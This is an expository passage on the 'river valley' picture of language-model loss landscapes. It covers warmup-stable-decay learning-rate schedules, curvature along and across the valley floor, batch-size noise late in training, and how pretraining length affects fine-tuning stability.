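Language-model training often stops while the loss is still falling, so the model may not be near a minimum at all. Wen, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Warmup-Stable-Decay Learning Rates*, describe its landscape as a river valley, with steep sides and a floor that slopes gently downhill. At every point on the river, the gradient lies along the flattest direction of the Hessian. Their simplest example is

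L(x₁, x₂) = ½γx₁² − x₂

where γ is now the curvature of the valley sides. The river is the line x₁ = 0, and the loss falls by 1 for every unit of movement in the x₂ direction. The curvature along the river is zero, as on a flat path, but the slope isn't. Gradient descent therefore moves along it by η at every step, even without noise.

This slope can easily outweigh the drift caused by noise. At a learning rate of 0.1, a slope of 0.002 along the floor would move the weights as fast as the noise-driven drift in the earlier illustrative estimate. The slope matters even more at lower learning rates, because the movement it causes is proportional to η, while noise-driven drift is proportional to η².

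Wen and colleagues use the river to explain a common training schedule, in which the learning rate warms up, stays constant for most of the run and then falls quickly at the end. The loss stays relatively high during the constant stage and drops sharply once the learning rate falls. They argue that a high learning rate moves the weights quickly along the river but also makes them bounce high up the sides. Lowering it lets the weights settle near the river, which reveals progress that the bouncing had hidden. They prove this for a straight river with noise only across it, assuming that the curvature changes little along it, an assumption that leaves out most of the noise-driven drift.

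They tested the river-valley picture on a GPT-2 with 124 million weights. After training on 20 billion tokens (pieces of text), they continued for another 5 billion, once at a constant learning rate and once while lowering it. On the straight line between the constant-rate run's weights at 20 and 25 billion tokens, the loss dipped in the middle, as it would between points on opposite sides of a valley. On the corresponding line for the other run, the loss fell smoothly. Both results fit a river valley, but two lines through such a large space can't show that there is only one river.

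The valley's steep sides and flat floor may come from different parts of language. Wen and colleagues analysed a toy language in which each city has its own distribution of residents' names. At the best solution, the total curvature for a city is 1 minus the sum of the squared probabilities of its names. If two names are equally common, the curvature is 0.5. If one name has a probability of 99%, the curvature is about 0.02. Predictable facts therefore correspond to flat directions, and uncertain choices to steep ones. If real language works the same way, two models at different points along the valley floor differ in the facts they have learned, and the later one has a lower loss, so they aren't equally good alternatives at opposite ends of a flat path.

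Many later researchers have adopted this picture. *Through the River* (2025) lists several groups that reached similar descriptions independently, and *AMUSE* (2026) describes new optimisers that strengthen steps along the river or damp the bouncing across it. The earlier evidence that steps in the steepest directions do little to lower the loss fits this picture but doesn't show whether the valley floor forks.

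Liu and colleagues combine the sloping floor with the changing width of the valley:

L(x, y) = c(y) + ½a(y)x²

The slope of c, the loss along the valley floor, pushes the weights along the floor even without noise. The entropic push comes from changes in a, the curvature across the floor. In experiments on GPT-2, the entropic push was only weak early in training, as expected if the slope dominates then.

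Noise seems to matter more later in training. Zhou and colleagues compared language models trained with batches of 0.49 million and 7.8 million tokens. After the early drop in curvature, the landscape was wider around the small-batch model, while their theory predicts that large batches reach lower loss. They recommend starting with small batches and increasing their size late in training. Their measurements show that noise affects the local shape of the landscape late in a run, but they don't show whether the two models had entered different valleys or were at different places in the same one.

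Further training can also make the choice of minimum sensitive to small changes again. Kwok and colleagues fine-tuned copies of BERT, a language model, from checkpoints after 20,000, 200,000 and 2 million steps of pretraining. Small changes early in fine-tuning led to barriers between the finished copies. On two of the five tasks, the barriers were largest for the checkpoint with the most pretraining. They saw the same tendency in OLMo, a larger language model, when they fine-tuned it on mathematics problems. But in their image classifiers, more pretraining made the outcome more stable.
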